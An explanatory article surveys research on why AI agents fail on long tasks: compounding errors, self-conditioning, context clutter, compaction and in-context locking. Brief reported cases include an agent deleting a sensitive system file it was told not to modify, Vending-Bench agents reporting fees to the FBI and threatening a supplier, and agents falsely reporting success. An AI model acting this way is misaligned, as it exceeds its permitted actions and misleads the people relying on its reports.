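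Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, analysed how much damage this can do. Let ε be the program's chance of a mistake at each step while it is in situations the expert would encounter, and let T be the number of steps. The chance that its first mistake comes at any particular step is at most ε. In the worst case, it then gets every remaining step wrong, which adds up to T mistakes. Multiplying the two and adding up over all T steps gives

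expected mistakes ≤ T × ε × T = εT²

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives the limit on mistakes in T steps as the smaller of εT² and T, since a program can't make more than one mistake per step. Doubling the length can therefore quadruple the number of mistakes.

If a program has a 0.1% chance of error at each step and recovers immediately from every mistake, it will make 0.1 mistakes on average in a 100-step task and 1 in a 1,000-step task. If it never recovers, so that every step after its first mistake is also wrong, it will make about 5 mistakes on average in the shorter task and about 370 in the longer one, which is about 75 times as many.

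This is a worst case, and on many tasks a program that simply copies demonstrations will do better. But according to *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (2021), Ross and Bagnell also showed that no better general guarantee exists for such a program. The result concerns the number of mistakes, not the chance of a flawless run, which is 37% for both programs in the example over 1,000 steps. The squared growth in mistakes matters for jobs that can still succeed after one mistake but not after hundreds, which includes most of what people ask agents to do.

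The running sum fits this account only partly. A history full of wrong totals makes the next addition less reliable, but it doesn't make every later one wrong. The model also seems to be following a pattern it recognises, so unfamiliarity alone doesn't explain the errors. In both cases, each output becomes part of the next input, so an error changes the conditions for the next step. Ross and Bagnell proposed training the program over several rounds of practice so that it can encounter the consequences of its own mistakes. Developers now do something similar when they train language models on their own attempts through reinforcement learning.

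### Why thinking helps, and where it may not

Developers use reinforcement learning to train thinking models to write out their reasoning before they answer. When Sinha and colleagues turned thinking on in the Qwen3 models, self-conditioning disappeared. Turn accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same however many earlier answers were wrong, even when all were.

The paper offers two possible reasons. The first is that reinforcement learning rewards correct results, which may weaken a model's tendency to continue whatever pattern it sees. The second is that the harness removed the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model approached each new turn more independently. The models' written reasoning didn't refer back to their previous answers, which supports the second explanation. A model that ignores its old totals presumably has to add up the earlier words again, which takes more work but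 prevents an earlier wrong total from affecting the new one. Making a model larger doesn't change its tendency to follow patterns or the text it reads.

Asking the Gemma3 models, which don't have a trained thinking mode, to reason step by step didn't have the same effect. They still became less accurate as the planted errors increased. That experiment is harder to interpret because each planted answer also needed planted reasoning. If the reasoning is correct but the answer beside it is wrong, the model has to resolve a contradiction as well as do the sum.

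Telling the models to recheck their previous total before each addition helped Gemma3 at first, but the extra text soon filled the context and accuracy collapsed. The Qwen3 thinking models gained almost nothing, and they sometimes made new arithmetic errors while checking. Showing a model only its most recent turns worked much better. A shorter history contains fewer old mistakes, and the latest total is all the model needs to continue.

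Thinking also lets a model complete many more steps within a single turn. Sinha and colleagues gave each model a growing list of words to add up in one go and recorded the longest list it could handle with at least 80% success. DeepSeek-V3 failed at four words when it had to answer directly, while DeepSeek-R1, the thinking model built on it, managed more than a hundred. Among the leading models of mid-2025, the results were:

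| Model | Steps in one turn at 80% success | Implied error rate, if constant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 steps |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

The last column applies the multiplying-errors formula to the paper's figures. Adding a list of numbers is a slightly lenient test, because a model could in principle add many of them in parallel, so the researchers repeated the test with chains of 2 × 2 matrices, small grids of numbers that are harder to multiply in parallel. No model could multiply even two matrices without written reasoning, but the models could multiply considerably longer chains with it.

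Thinking may not protect a model on tasks where it has to use its earlier work. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on eight reasoning tasks and found that failed attempts in the context reduced performance by 10–20%. The new attempts tended to contain errors structurally similar to the old ones. This happened even when the model had correctly identified the earlier attempt as wrong, and removing errors from the context restored only part of the lost performance.

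The two findings are compatible if the outcome depends on whether a model can ignore its past answers. In the running sum, it can recalculate from the words it has received, but an agent halfway through changing a program has to work with the code it has already written. Sinha and colleagues also read labelled records of failed agent runs and estimated that between 20% and 48% of the failures, depending on the benchmark, resembled self-conditioning, though they acknowledge that judging individual steps is subjective. Their experiment shows that thinking removes the effect on one simple task, which isn't enough to assume that it does so for agents in general.

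### Sudden collapse in HORIZON

Most agents have to make their own plan. For their HORIZON benchmark, Wang and colleagues lengthened existing tasks while keeping the type of work the same, and collected more than 3,100 runs with GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet. The tasks covered websites, operating systems, databases and a simulated pair of robot arms.

Success rates dropped sharply in every field, but at different task lengths. Web agents' success collapsed after a small extension, while agents working with operating systems and databases kept a moderate success rate through longer extensions. Robot tasks became much harder with almost any extension. The GPT-5 agent's success rate fell from 93% on the shortest tasks to 41%, 26% and then 7% as the tasks got longer, and Claude's fell from 96% to 26%, 11% and then 4%.

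Compounding independent errors can't easily explain the first of those drops. If an agent succeeds on 93% of short tasks and each has an independent risk of failure, it would have to do about twelve in a row for its success rate to fall to 41%. Claude's drop from 96% to 26% would take about 33. The longer robot tasks had far fewer parts than that, so each part must have become harder when combined with others.

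The design of the robot test probably made this worse, because the model wrote a complete list of movements in advance and the simulator then carried it out. If the first cube landed in the wrong place, the model could not notice and adjust the remaining movements. This is close to a case where every error is fatal, and it is weak evidence about an agent that can look at the table after each move.

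The start of the web and operating-system curves also needs some caution, because Wang and colleagues chose starting tasks that GPT-5-mini had solved every time in a trial run. It probably solved some of these tasks usually but not always, so its success rate would have fallen somewhat on a second attempt even at the same length. The number of actions added by each extension also varies by field, so a sudden drop on the graph may partly reflect a large increase in the work required.

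The failures suggest that extra length brought new kinds of difficulty. The researchers used a language model to label what went wrong, after checking its judgements against a person's on 40 failed runs. Planning mistakes and lost information became more common as tasks grew. One agent, for example, was told not to modify sensitive system files but later wrote a script that deleted one, although the instruction was still in its context. Sinha and colleagues had deliberately removed the need to plan, but HORIZON did not, so its results don't show how much of the decline comes from execution alone.

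### Does success fall faster than multiplying errors predict?

*Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) tested ten open models on 396 tasks in software, web research and document processing. The tasks were sorted into four bands by how long a person would need to complete them. The study used two harnesses and three attempts per task, giving 23,392 runs. With the standard harness, mean success was 76.3% in the shortest band and 59.8%, 50.5% and 52.1% in the successively longer ones.

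The argument rests on two of the ten models and on the assumption that tasks in the second band are twice as long as those in the first, and tasks in the third four times as long. If so, Mistral Nemo's 53.5% success rate on short tasks should fall to 29% in the second band, but it fell to 12.1%. Qwen3 30B's 75.8% should fall to 33% in the third band, but it fell to 22.2%.

The last column below shows the average result of the same calculation for all ten models, with each model's success rate on short tasks raised to the power of two, four or eight. The power of eight, used for the last band, simply continues the doubling.

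| Human working time | Mean success | Predicted by multiplying errors |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 minutes | 76.3% | (starting point) |
| 5–30 minutes | 59.8% | 62% |
| 30–120 minutes | 50.5% | 46% |
| Over 120 minutes | 52.1% | 29% |

Success was slightly below the prediction in the second band, but above it in the third and far above it in the fourth. DeepSeek V3, for example, succeeded on 92.9% of the shortest tasks, which would imply 55% in the last band, but it achieved 79.8%. The assumed lengths are also conservative, because the upper limits of the first three bands rise from 5 to 30 to 120 minutes, and larger multiples would lower the predictions further. The averages therefore don't support the claim that success falls faster than multiplying errors would predict, although the claim may be true of particular models.

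The four bands also contain different tasks, and the time a task takes a person was a poor guide to how much an agent had to do. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes might need only four to eight tool calls, while a software task of the same length needed 15 to 25. Scores ranged from 0 to 1, with credit for partly finished work. Software scores fell from 0.90 in the shortest band to 0.44 in the longest, while document scores fell only from 0.74 to 0.71.

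The share of GLM-4.5 Air's runs that ended before it had finished the first part of the task rose from 1% in the shortest band to 25% in the longest. Khanal and colleagues see this as evidence of mistakes leading to more mistakes, but an agent that fails on the first part has had little time to accumulate them. A more natural explanation is that the long tasks were harder from the start.

Their second harness gave the agents a memory by letting them save notes and showing them all their notes before every step. On the longer tasks, six of the ten models did worse with this memory and four did about the same. Kimi K2.5 lost the most, 0.14 on the partial-credit scale. Taking notes used up steps, and the growing notes took up space in the context. Since every run also had a limit on its steps and the total text the model could read, this would have hurt most on long tasks. The result is a good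 reason to test a simple notebook before adding one to an agent, but it doesn't rule out a more selective memory.

### Step count and context length

Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, tried to separate the number of steps from the length of the context. The study is by one author, and it uses nine older models, most of them small, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku. Three of its task families involve tracking account balances, following a variable through a series of changes, and editing a string of letters. In each, the model carries out between 2 and 32 operations, and Mittal presents the same operations in three ways:

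- In the normal version, one instruction arrives per turn and the model sees the full history.
- In the trimmed version, the number of turns is the same, but the model sees only recent turns and a record of the current state.
- In the single-prompt version, all the instructions arrive together.

Success was lower and fell faster when the context was trimmed, whereas trimming should have helped if a long context were the main problem. Mittal's fitted slopes imply that doubling the number of operations would reduce a 50% success rate to 39% in the normal version and 33% in the trimmed one. In the single-prompt version, it would fall to 40%, a decline statistically indistinguishable from the normal version's, though success was lower from the start. Mittal concludes that performance declines because of the number of steps, not the amount of text.

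The comparison doesn't fully justify that conclusion. Trimming the history removed information as well as shortening the text, and Mittal suggests that models did worse because they had lost their own earlier reasoning. That loss could easily have hidden any benefit from the shorter text. The full history, at no more than 32 short operations, may also have been too short to hurt performance much.

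A fourth task family is closer to an agent's ordinary work. The model follows a hidden chain of links, using a tool to reveal each link before it can find the next. Seven of the nine models succeeded every time with two links, but none succeeded more than a third of the time with sixteen. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded every time with four links, 87% of the time with eight, and only 13% of the time with sixteen. If its failure rate per link had stayed constant, doubling the chain from eight links to sixteen would have lowered its success rate only to 76%. The reported rates are all multiples of one-fifteenth, which suggests about fifteen runs for each combination of model and chain length, so small differences between models may just be chance.

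Mittal also reports that accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third. This may be another sign that errors encourage more errors, depending on how the steps were scored. If a step counts as wrong because it starts from a wrong balance, accuracy will fall over the run even when the risk of a new mistake is constant. The turn accuracy that Sinha and colleagues used avoids this problem.

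The study's projections for real agent tasks are unreliable. Mittal projects 42% success on eight-step tasks from a mean per-step reliability of 0.61, but 0.61 to the eighth power is about 2%. Averaging the success rates of very reliable and very unreliable models could produce a figure like 42%, but then a single reliability of 0.61 would not describe those models.

Showing a model only its recent turns helped in the running sum but did harm in Mittal's tasks. In the running sum, the latest total contains everything the model needs, so older turns can only mislead it. But an agent that loses an account balance or the reason for an earlier choice can't continue correctly, however short its context is. *LEAD* (2026) found that dividing a task into isolated steps did more to keep long runs reliable than cutting the context. *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local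 Continuations* (2026) has the model summarise its earlier work, on the hypothesis that even its own irrelevant output can make it less reliable. Both methods depend on passing forward whatever the next step needs, which is easy for a single number and much harder for the state of a half-finished program.

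## Web and search agents with a long, cluttered history

A web agent's history is harder to trim than the history of a running sum, because the few lines the agent will still need are mixed in with pages, search results, dead ends and completed subtasks. Irrelevant history can greatly reduce an agent's success rate, and search agents do better when their harness lets less of it into the context. But some agents get stuck on an early mistake regardless of how much context space they have left, and trimming can remove a detail that a later step depends on.

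### The same task after unrelated work

Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Long-Context Reasoning in LLM-Based WebAgents*, split each task in two and inserted records of unrelated tasks between the halves. For example, the agent might have to find hotels near a particular airport in the first half and restaurants near the same airport in the second, which requires remembering the airport. The researchers added enough records to bring the context to 25,000 tokens, then repeated the test at five more lengths up to 150,000. They left out any task that the second half might reasonably refer to. For comparison, they also ran the second half straight after the first.

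The tasks ran on live websites. The researchers started with 543 tasks, many of which no longer worked because the sites had changed, and kept 56 that an agent using Claude 3.5 or 3.7 had completed. To succeed, an agent had to pass every checkpoint in a task, such as opening the right game's page in an online shop and clicking a particular button.

GPT-4.1 succeeded 44.4% of the time without the extra errands and 2.7% with 150,000 tokens of history, while o4-mini went from 46.2% to 21.2%. The paper's summary, repeated in a review by Albayaydh and colleagues, gives a fall from 40–50% to less than 10%, but o4-mini fell much less than that. It was also the only reasoning model in the test, alongside GPT-4.1, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude 3.7 with its thinking mode off. This fits the finding that thinking protected models in the running sum, although comparing four different models can't show that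 thinking was the reason.

Besides lengthening the history, the researchers moved the agent to the website where the last errand had ended, so it first had to work out which site it should be on. Success dropped sharply as soon as they inserted any errands, and the mix of errors showed no clear trend as the history grew further. The table shows how often agents returned to the right site, averaged over all history lengths. The last column is calculated from the other two.

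| Model | Returned to the right site | Completed the task | Completed it, out of runs that returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 | 52% | 25% | 48% |
| o4-mini | 59% | 22% | 37% |
| Llama 4 (up to 75,000 tokens) | 60% | 17% | 29% |
| GPT-4.1 | 28% | 7% | 25% |

Once Claude returned to the right site, it did about as well as the models did with no errands in between, so much of its drop in performance came from not returning. However, the runs that returned may have had easier tasks. Even after returning, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini did worse than they did without the errands.

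Agents that failed to return to their original task usually carried on with the last errand. If the task was to find the park map for Six Flags in Mexico and the last errand was a restaurant search on Yelp, the agent tended to keep looking for restaurants. One agent treated the errand as its task and so reported success. Others recovered only part of the original task. An agent that should have looked for cruises from Miami to the Bahamas went back to the right cruise company's site, ran a general search and stopped.

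In 44% of GPT-4.1's runs and 43% of o4-mini's, the agent kept repeating an ineffective action until it ran out of steps. It did this even though its prompt included instructions not to repeat its last action and an explanation of how to break out of a loop.

All four models date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, and much stronger ones have since replaced them, so these percentages don't describe current agents. Many of the tasks also didn't divide naturally into two. That may be why the models failed more than half of all the tasks even without the errands, although an agent had completed every task in its original form.

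### How a requirement gets lost

A language model draws on its context through attention, which gives every earlier token a weight, and the weights add up to one. In a simplified version with one relevant item and N irrelevant ones, the relevant item's share is

weight = eˢ / (eˢ + N)

where s measures how much better the relevant item matches what the model is looking for. With s at 7, the relevant item gets 52% of the weight among 1,000 irrelevant ones, 10% among 10,000 and 1% among 100,000. A real model runs many such calculations at once, and training can sharpen the match, so the formula doesn't predict an error rate. But it shows why irrelevant text isn't harmless, and why text that resembles the right answer does the most damage.

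*Lost in the Middle* (Liu et al., 2023) found that models of the time used information at the start or end of a long prompt better than information in the middle. The study tested fixed documents, whereas an agent's context grows and changes as it works.

Suppose a charity asks an agent to organise a training day and says in its first message that the room must have step-free access, because one speaker uses a wheelchair. The agent chooses a ground-floor room at step 40. When it tries to pay at step 150, someone else has taken the room, and the booking site offers a cheaper one upstairs. The agent needs the access requirement from step 1 to decide whether to accept.

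The requirement is still in the context, but if each step has added 1,000 tokens, it is a sentence of perhaps 20 tokens among 150,000. Dozens of venue pages also mention access, and some mean access to the car park or the nearest station. The page from step 40 still lists the ground-floor room as available, and the agent has to recognise that the newer page overrides it. The last fifty steps have been about catering and prices, so the most recent pattern in the context is choosing the cheapest offer.

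Compaction causes a different problem. Suppose the harness replaces the history at step 100 with a summary: "Venue: Mill Hall, ground-floor room, £400. Still to do: catering, payment." The summary sensibly omits the access requirement, because the agent had already met it and neither remaining task seemed to depend on it. At step 150, the agent can't find the requirement however carefully it reads, and it can't tell from the summary that anything is missing. With the full history, a reminder to check the original requirements before paying might have been enough.

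A harness can prevent this loss by keeping the user's first message word for word. It's harder to protect facts the agent learns later, such as the width of the speaker's wheelchair, which she gives in an email at step 60. To measure how often compaction causes such failures, researchers could give agents the same requirement at step 1, compact the history in half of the runs, and count how often agents in each group violate the requirement at step 150. An overall success rate can't show this, because it combines lost requirements with every other kind of mistake.

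A cluttered history can also lead an agent to add more clutter. Albayaydh and colleagues describe software agents that, as their conversations grew, increasingly reread files they had already processed, repeated tool calls that had failed, and wrote redundant summaries. Each of these added text for the model to read at the next step.

### Search agents that read less

Web pages are long, and most of their content is irrelevant to the task. Gaur and Lane (2026) write in *Signal-Driven Observation for Long-Horizon Web Agents* that agents routinely take in tens of thousands of tokens of page structure at every action. They propose using a separate model call to read the page and pass on only the relevant elements, and making that call only when a detector signals the need rather than after every click.

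*Lost in the Maze* (Yen, Lee and colleagues, 2025) measured what search agents gain from reading less. In the simplest design tested, based on ReAct, every search returned ten results with up to 10,000 characters from each page, so one search could add 100,000 characters to the context. On most questions, the agent ran out of context within ten turns. A second design, Search-o1, had a model summarise the ten pages before adding anything to the context. Its context lasted longer, but it still had to fetch and process every page, so it tended to run out of tool calls.

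The researchers' own system, SLIM, separates searching from reading. A search returns only titles, addresses and short extracts. If a result looks promising, the agent can open the page with a second tool, which returns only the section that best matches what the agent is looking for. After a fixed number of turns, the model replaces the whole history with a summary.

With OpenAI's o3 as the model, SLIM correctly answered 56% of questions on BrowseComp, a test that requires long searches for obscure facts. Search-o1 answered 48% at a similar cost, and made far more tool calls. The next table gives results for three open models on BrowseComp and on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of difficult academic questions that often depend more on reasoning than on searching. Each pair of figures lists Search-o1 first and SLIM second.

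| Model and test | Correct answers | Tool calls per question | Cost per question (US cents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 Flash, BrowseComp | 7.7% → 17.3% | 155 → 52 | 15.9 → 4.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, BrowseComp | 6.0% → 20.0% | 46 → 71 | 4.4 → 12.5 |
| Tongyi-DeepResearch-30B, BrowseComp | 14.3% → 19.7% | 70 → 62 | 11.1 → 8.3 |
| GLM-4.7 Flash, HLE | 9.7% → 13.7% | 49 → 20 | 5.3 → 2.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, HLE | 16.0% → 19.0% | 10 → 8 | 1.1 → 1.3 |
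| Tongyi-DeepResearch-30B, HLE | 20.0% → 19.7% | 44 → 23 | 8.4 → 5.3 |

All three models gained more on BrowseComp, where searches are longer, as we would expect if clutter builds up during a search. GPT-OSS-120B gained a lot there, but at almost three times the cost, so part of its gain may come from doing more work. These comparisons are also between whole systems, so they don't separate the effect of the shorter search results from that of the summaries.

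Yen and colleagues also used a language model to look for mistakes in the o3 runs. Of SLIM's wrong answers, 19% contained claims that nothing in its search supported, compared with 47% of Search-o1's. SLIM's rate was lower partly because it declined to answer 28% of questions, while Search-o1 declined only 4%. But the improvement is real, because on 300 questions the percentages work out to about 9 unsupported answers from SLIM and 67 from Search-o1.

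SLIM still overlooked important text. In 31% of its runs, the correct answer appeared in the results but the agent didn't use it. SLIM failed in 44% of its runs, so this accounts for about 70% of the failures. Search-o1 overlooked the answer in 26% of its runs. The ReAct agent did so in less than 1%, mainly because it rarely searched long enough to come across the answer. Some of these answers may have been hard to recognise, since a name in a long list means little until the agent has connected it with the clues. A summary could also have dropped a name that didn't yet seem important.

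Programming agents can also benefit from selective reading. *The Limits of Long-Context Reasoning in Automated Bug Fixing* questions the assumption that models can reason directly over entire codebases. Models did substantially better in an agent loop, where they could open files as needed. GPT-5-nano fixed up to 31% of a sample of 100 bugs this way.

### In-context locking

An agent may also fail because it sticks to its first assumptions or habits and doesn't revise them when the evidence changes. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call this in-context locking in *UltraHorizon*. It resembles self-conditioning, in that the model continues a pattern from its own history, but here the pattern is a strategy or belief that may have been reasonable when the agent adopted it.

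UltraHorizon tests this with three games in which the agent has to discover hidden rules. In one, it moves around a ten-by-ten grid where five letters have hidden effects. Landing on an A, for example, adds two points if the total number of steps is divisible by three, and otherwise takes one away. The agent has to guess what each letter does, design tests for its guesses, and submit an explanation of each letter. The other two games involve rules for transforming letter sequences and the genetics of an invented organism with three copies of each gene. At the heaviest setting, runs average more than 200,000 tokens and 400 tool calls. People scored higher than all five models tested, which included Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.

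As evidence of locking, the paper reports token entropy, which is high when a model spreads probability across many possible next tokens and low when it puts nearly all of it on one. Entropy is 1 bit when two tokens are equally likely and 0.08 bits when the odds are 99 to 1. For GLM-4.5, one of the models, median entropy fell as runs went on, then rose slightly when it wrote its final answer. Luo and colleagues take the drop as confirmation, but entropy would also fall if the agent had found the right rules or was writing tool calls in a format it had used many times before.

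The SLIM analysis found similar behaviour in search agents. On one question, the answer was a Kenyan actor, but the agent used most of its queries on Filipina actresses because of misleading early results. SLIM keeps a tidier context than Search-o1 and the ReAct agent, but it made this kind of mistake about as often. It used more than half of its searches on a single wrong candidate in 9.7% of runs, compared with 9.3% for each of the other two.

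In a further test on the grid, GLM-4.5 could explore without a limit while the researchers varied the number of letters. Its score fell from 34.4% of the available points with one letter to 5.6% with five, and the researchers concluded that task length is probably the main obstacle. However, each letter is worth 20 points, so the agent earned roughly the same number of points each time, about 7 with one letter and about 5.6 with two to five. Its average number of tool calls rose only from 46 to 88, so it made far fewer per letter. The percentage may have fallen because the agent stopped too early, rather than because it lost its way in a long history.

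More steps didn't reliably help either. GLM-4.5's score on the grid peaked at 7.30 out of 100 with a budget of 125 steps and fell to 6.56 with 150. That drop is too small to mean much, since one more correct rule in one of the 32 runs would make up most of it. On the genetics game, the agent did best with the smallest budget, 25 steps.

The standard harness in these tests limited the context to 128,000 tokens and deleted the oldest messages once a run passed 200 messages. In the longest runs, an agent would therefore have lost its first observations unless it had written them down. Luo and colleagues got better results from a harness that waited until the context was almost full, cleared everything except the standing instructions, and then told the agent to reread its notes. Notes hurt most models in Khanal and colleagues' tests, but those notes were added to the history instead of replacing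 it.

### Breakdowns and a full memory

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) found no clear sign that agents start to fail as their context fills up, which suggests that clutter is not the whole explanation. In the study, agents ran a simulated vending machine business, starting with $500 and paying a $2 daily fee. They ordered stock, filled the machine, set prices and collected the money. Each job is simple, but a run could last for 2,000 messages and use about 25 million tokens in total. At each step, the model saw only the last 30,000 tokens of its history, although it could save unlimited notes.

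Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model in the test, finished with an average of $2,218 over five runs, compared with $844 for the one person who tried. But in its worst run it sold nothing. Every model had runs that went wrong, often because the agent assumed on the morning of the delivery date in a supplier's email that the goods had already arrived, although they were due later that day. When it couldn't stock the machine, it didn't wait and check again. In Claude's worst run, it declared the business closed, found that the daily fee was still leaving its account, and reported the charges to the FBI as a cybercrime.

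An accurate observation can cause harm if an agent keeps relying on it after it goes out of date. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked the storeroom once, before a delivery came, and treated what it found as current for weeks. It sent the supplier daily demands and eventually gave him one second's notice of legal action.

Backlund and Petersson compared the day each model stopped making sales with the day its 30,000-token memory filled up. Sonnet's memory filled on day 51 on average, and its sales stopped on day 102. Haiku's sales stopped on day 8, before its memory filled on day 32. Across nine models, the correlation between the two dates was 0.17, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

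This is good evidence against a sudden failure at the moment the memory fills. It's weaker evidence that memory played no part, because it compares nine averages, not individual runs. Seven of the nine models stopped selling after their memory had filled, which would also happen if agents ran into trouble some time after losing an old but important message. The test also couldn't show what happens with a much longer context, because of the 30,000-token limit.

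Another Vending-Bench experiment suggests that a larger context can do harm. GPT-4o mini did worse with 60,000 tokens of memory than with 30,000, and better with 10,000. Each size had only five runs, and results varied widely between them, so this is suggestive at best. Still, Vending-Bench is not proof that context doesn't matter. It shows most clearly that an agent can start from one false belief and fail with plenty of room left in its context.

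The successor, Vending-Bench 2, extends the business to a full simulated year. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page, it adds difficulties such as dishonest suppliers, and its main score is an average over five runs. That average can't show whether breakdowns coincided with a full context. *AutoVend* (2026) notes that final results on such tests reveal little about why agents succeed or fail. A seller's decisions also affect stock and cash long afterwards, so an agent may run out of money in October because of a bad purchase in March, even if it has made no mistakes since.

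### What an agent can safely forget

Trimming works best on material that the agent can get back. SLIM can leave out most of a web page because the agent still has the address and can reopen it. The same is true of a file in a repository or a figure in a database, and fetching these again also gives the agent the current version, whereas an old copy in the context may mislead it.

If the history holds the only copy of a user's requirement, the reason for rejecting an option or the result of an experiment that can't be repeated, deleting it removes it for good. Mittal's models did worse when trimming removed their earlier reasoning, and an agent that loses its record of why it rejected a supplier may return to the same one. A detail can also change from useless to essential during a task, as the access requirement did when the first room became unavailable, so a person or model summarizing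 the history at step 100 has to guess which details the agent will need at step 150.

Keeping a complete record outside the context avoids that guess, but only if the agent consults it. In Vending-Bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a long summary of each day's business but never reread any of the summaries. UltraHorizon's harness avoided this problem by telling the agent to read its notes whenever it cleared the history. Chung and colleagues instead had the model write a short summary of the history relevant to its current task before each action. This deleted nothing and made the context slightly longer, but it modestly improved the results of three models at 150,000 tokens, presumably because it put the relevant facts together just before the model acted. In a few runs, the agent continued with its earlier task even though the summary was correct.

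Yen and colleagues report no clear winner among three methods that other researchers have tried: summarising the history, discarding all of it, and keeping only the most recent turns. A clean context also does not remove every effect of earlier work. In SlopCodeBench, where agents repeatedly extend the same program, the code deteriorates even though each stage starts with a fresh context, because the earlier decisions are still in the program.

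## Agent runs labelled step by step: the first mistake and what follows

In most of the tests described so far, researchers infer why agents fail from how often they succeed. Researchers can also read individual runs and mark the steps that went wrong. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) did this with 2,518 runs in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*. A step in these runs was more than ten times as likely to be wrong after a wrong step as after a right one, and most runs that contained a mistake failed. But the effect of a mistake depended heavily on the kind of task, and in software repair it hardly lowered the agent's chance of success. Across all tasks, about 43% of failed runs contained no step that the annotators could mark as wrong.

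### How annotators marked the mistakes

Most of the runs, 1,851 of them, come from Terminal-Bench, where an agent completes tasks by typing commands. Rahman and colleagues call this computer use, although it involves no screen or mouse. These runs average 33 steps. Another 565, averaging 28 steps, come from versions of SWE-bench, where an agent fixes reported bugs in real repositories, and 102, averaging 10 steps, come from BixBench, where it analyses biological data. The longest run has 200 steps. The two larger groups use models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.

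A step counts as a mistake if it meets three conditions. It must be a decision that changes something, so opening the wrong file to look at it doesn't count. It must be wrong on the evidence the agent had at that moment, not only in hindsight. And it must lead away from a solution. In the web shop with the tax bug, editing the wrong line would be a mistake if the agent had already seen a test result suggesting the bug was elsewhere. A later step can offset a mistake, which the study calls recovery, so a run can contain a mistake and still succeed.

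Two annotators independently looked for the first mistake in each run, and a third settled their disagreements. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, was 0.77 on whether a run contained a mistake and 0.73 on which step contained the first mistake. If two people would agree on half of the runs by chance, a kappa of 0.77 means that they agreed on about 88%. For the science runs, the annotators also saw suggestions from a language model, which may have drawn both of them towards the same step, although they were told to check every step themselves.

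People find it harder to agree on where a run went wrong as runs get longer. In *LongRCA Bench*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) asked computer science students to find the decisive mistake in failed runs that averaged 156 steps. When two people labelled the same run, they chose exactly the same step only 40% of the time, and their choices were more than 20 steps apart 38% of the time. Experts later settled the disagreements. In a run this long, there may be several steps that could reasonably be labelled the decisive mistake.

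Many of the software and terminal runs, along with their step labels, come from an existing collection, *CodeTracer* (2026). Its annotators worked backwards from the failing test to the step that produced the error, then to the earlier decision that led to that step, and so on until they reached a step with no faulty predecessor. They could also see the reference solution, which makes it hard to judge a step only on what the agent knew. Rahman and colleagues checked and standardised these labels, but the method may still have influenced them. The collection excludes runs that timed out and successful runs of fewer than ten steps, so its success rates don't represent everything the agents attempted.

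### What follows a first mistake

After a first mistake, the agent failed to complete the task in 69.5% of runs. In 38.5%, the agent never acknowledged in its written reasoning that anything had gone wrong, and in 72.6% it carried on anyway, either taking new actions or claiming that the task was done. All three happened together in 13.7% of runs, a combination the paper calls the failure signature.

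The table below compares the 69.5% with the figure for runs that contain no mistake. It uses the paper's counts and rounded percentages, so the last column is approximate.

| | Runs with a marked mistake | Of these, solved | Runs with no marked mistake | Of these, solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software repair | 259 | 72% | 306 | 76% |
| Terminal tasks | 829 | 19% | 1,022 | 50% |
| All runs, including science | 1,126 | 30% | 1,392 | 58% |

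In software repair, runs with a marked mistake succeeded only about four percentage points less often than runs without one. The low overall recovery rate therefore mostly reflects terminal tasks, which supply nearly three-quarters of the runs with mistakes. Terminal tasks were also harder for the agents, since about half of the runs with no marked mistake still failed, compared with about a quarter in software repair.

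Across all three fields, 588 failed runs, or about 43% of failures, had no marked mistake. Rahman and colleagues describe these as diffuse failures, which build up through several weak decisions with no single turning point. Their definition of a mistake allows another explanation. An agent could repair the web shop's tax calculation sensibly, given the evidence it had, and still fail a hidden test for a country nobody had mentioned. No step would count as a mistake, because the agent had no reason to look for the missing information. Under either explanation, a method that finds and corrects the first mistake would not help these runs.

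Agents also repair many of their mistakes. In *TRAJDEBUG*, Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026) had three annotators mark every error in 50 failed runs. They found 381, or between seven and eight per run. The paper defines the critical error in each run as the earliest one whose correction could have made the run succeed, if everything afterwards had gone right. Of the other 331 errors, the agents later repaired 62%. Another 31% lasted until the end, and 7% remained but did no harm, such as a miscount of search results that no later decision used. Even in these failed runs, the agents corrected most of their errors, so the first mistake in a run is often not the critical one.

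The first mistake can come midway through a run or later. In TRAVERSE, the benchmark that Rahman and colleagues built from their labelled runs, the median first mistake in software repair is at step 14, and the median run with a mistake has 23 steps. On terminal tasks, the first mistake comes much sooner, at a median of step 7, and the median run with a mistake has 24 steps. Qi and colleagues also found that critical errors often occur in the middle or late part of a run, because the agent spends its first steps gathering information and makes its important decisions afterwards.

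Rahman and colleagues conclude that agents fail on long tasks because they rarely catch and reverse a single early mistake, not because they make more mistakes than on short tasks. The study can't test whether agents make more mistakes on long tasks, since it doesn't compare short and long versions of the same task. Failure to reverse an early mistake explains the terminal runs much better than the software runs.

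### Wrong steps come in clusters

The step labels make it possible to test directly whether errors are independent and accuracy is constant, as the pⁿ formula assumes. In software repair, 3.0% of steps were wrong when the previous step was right, but 40.4% were wrong when the previous step was wrong. On terminal tasks, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. In both cases, an error was more than ten times as likely after a wrong step as after a right one.

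The rate after a right step gives the chance that a run of average length contains no mistake at all:

software repair: 0.97²⁸ ≈ 43%

terminal tasks: 0.947³³ ≈ 17%

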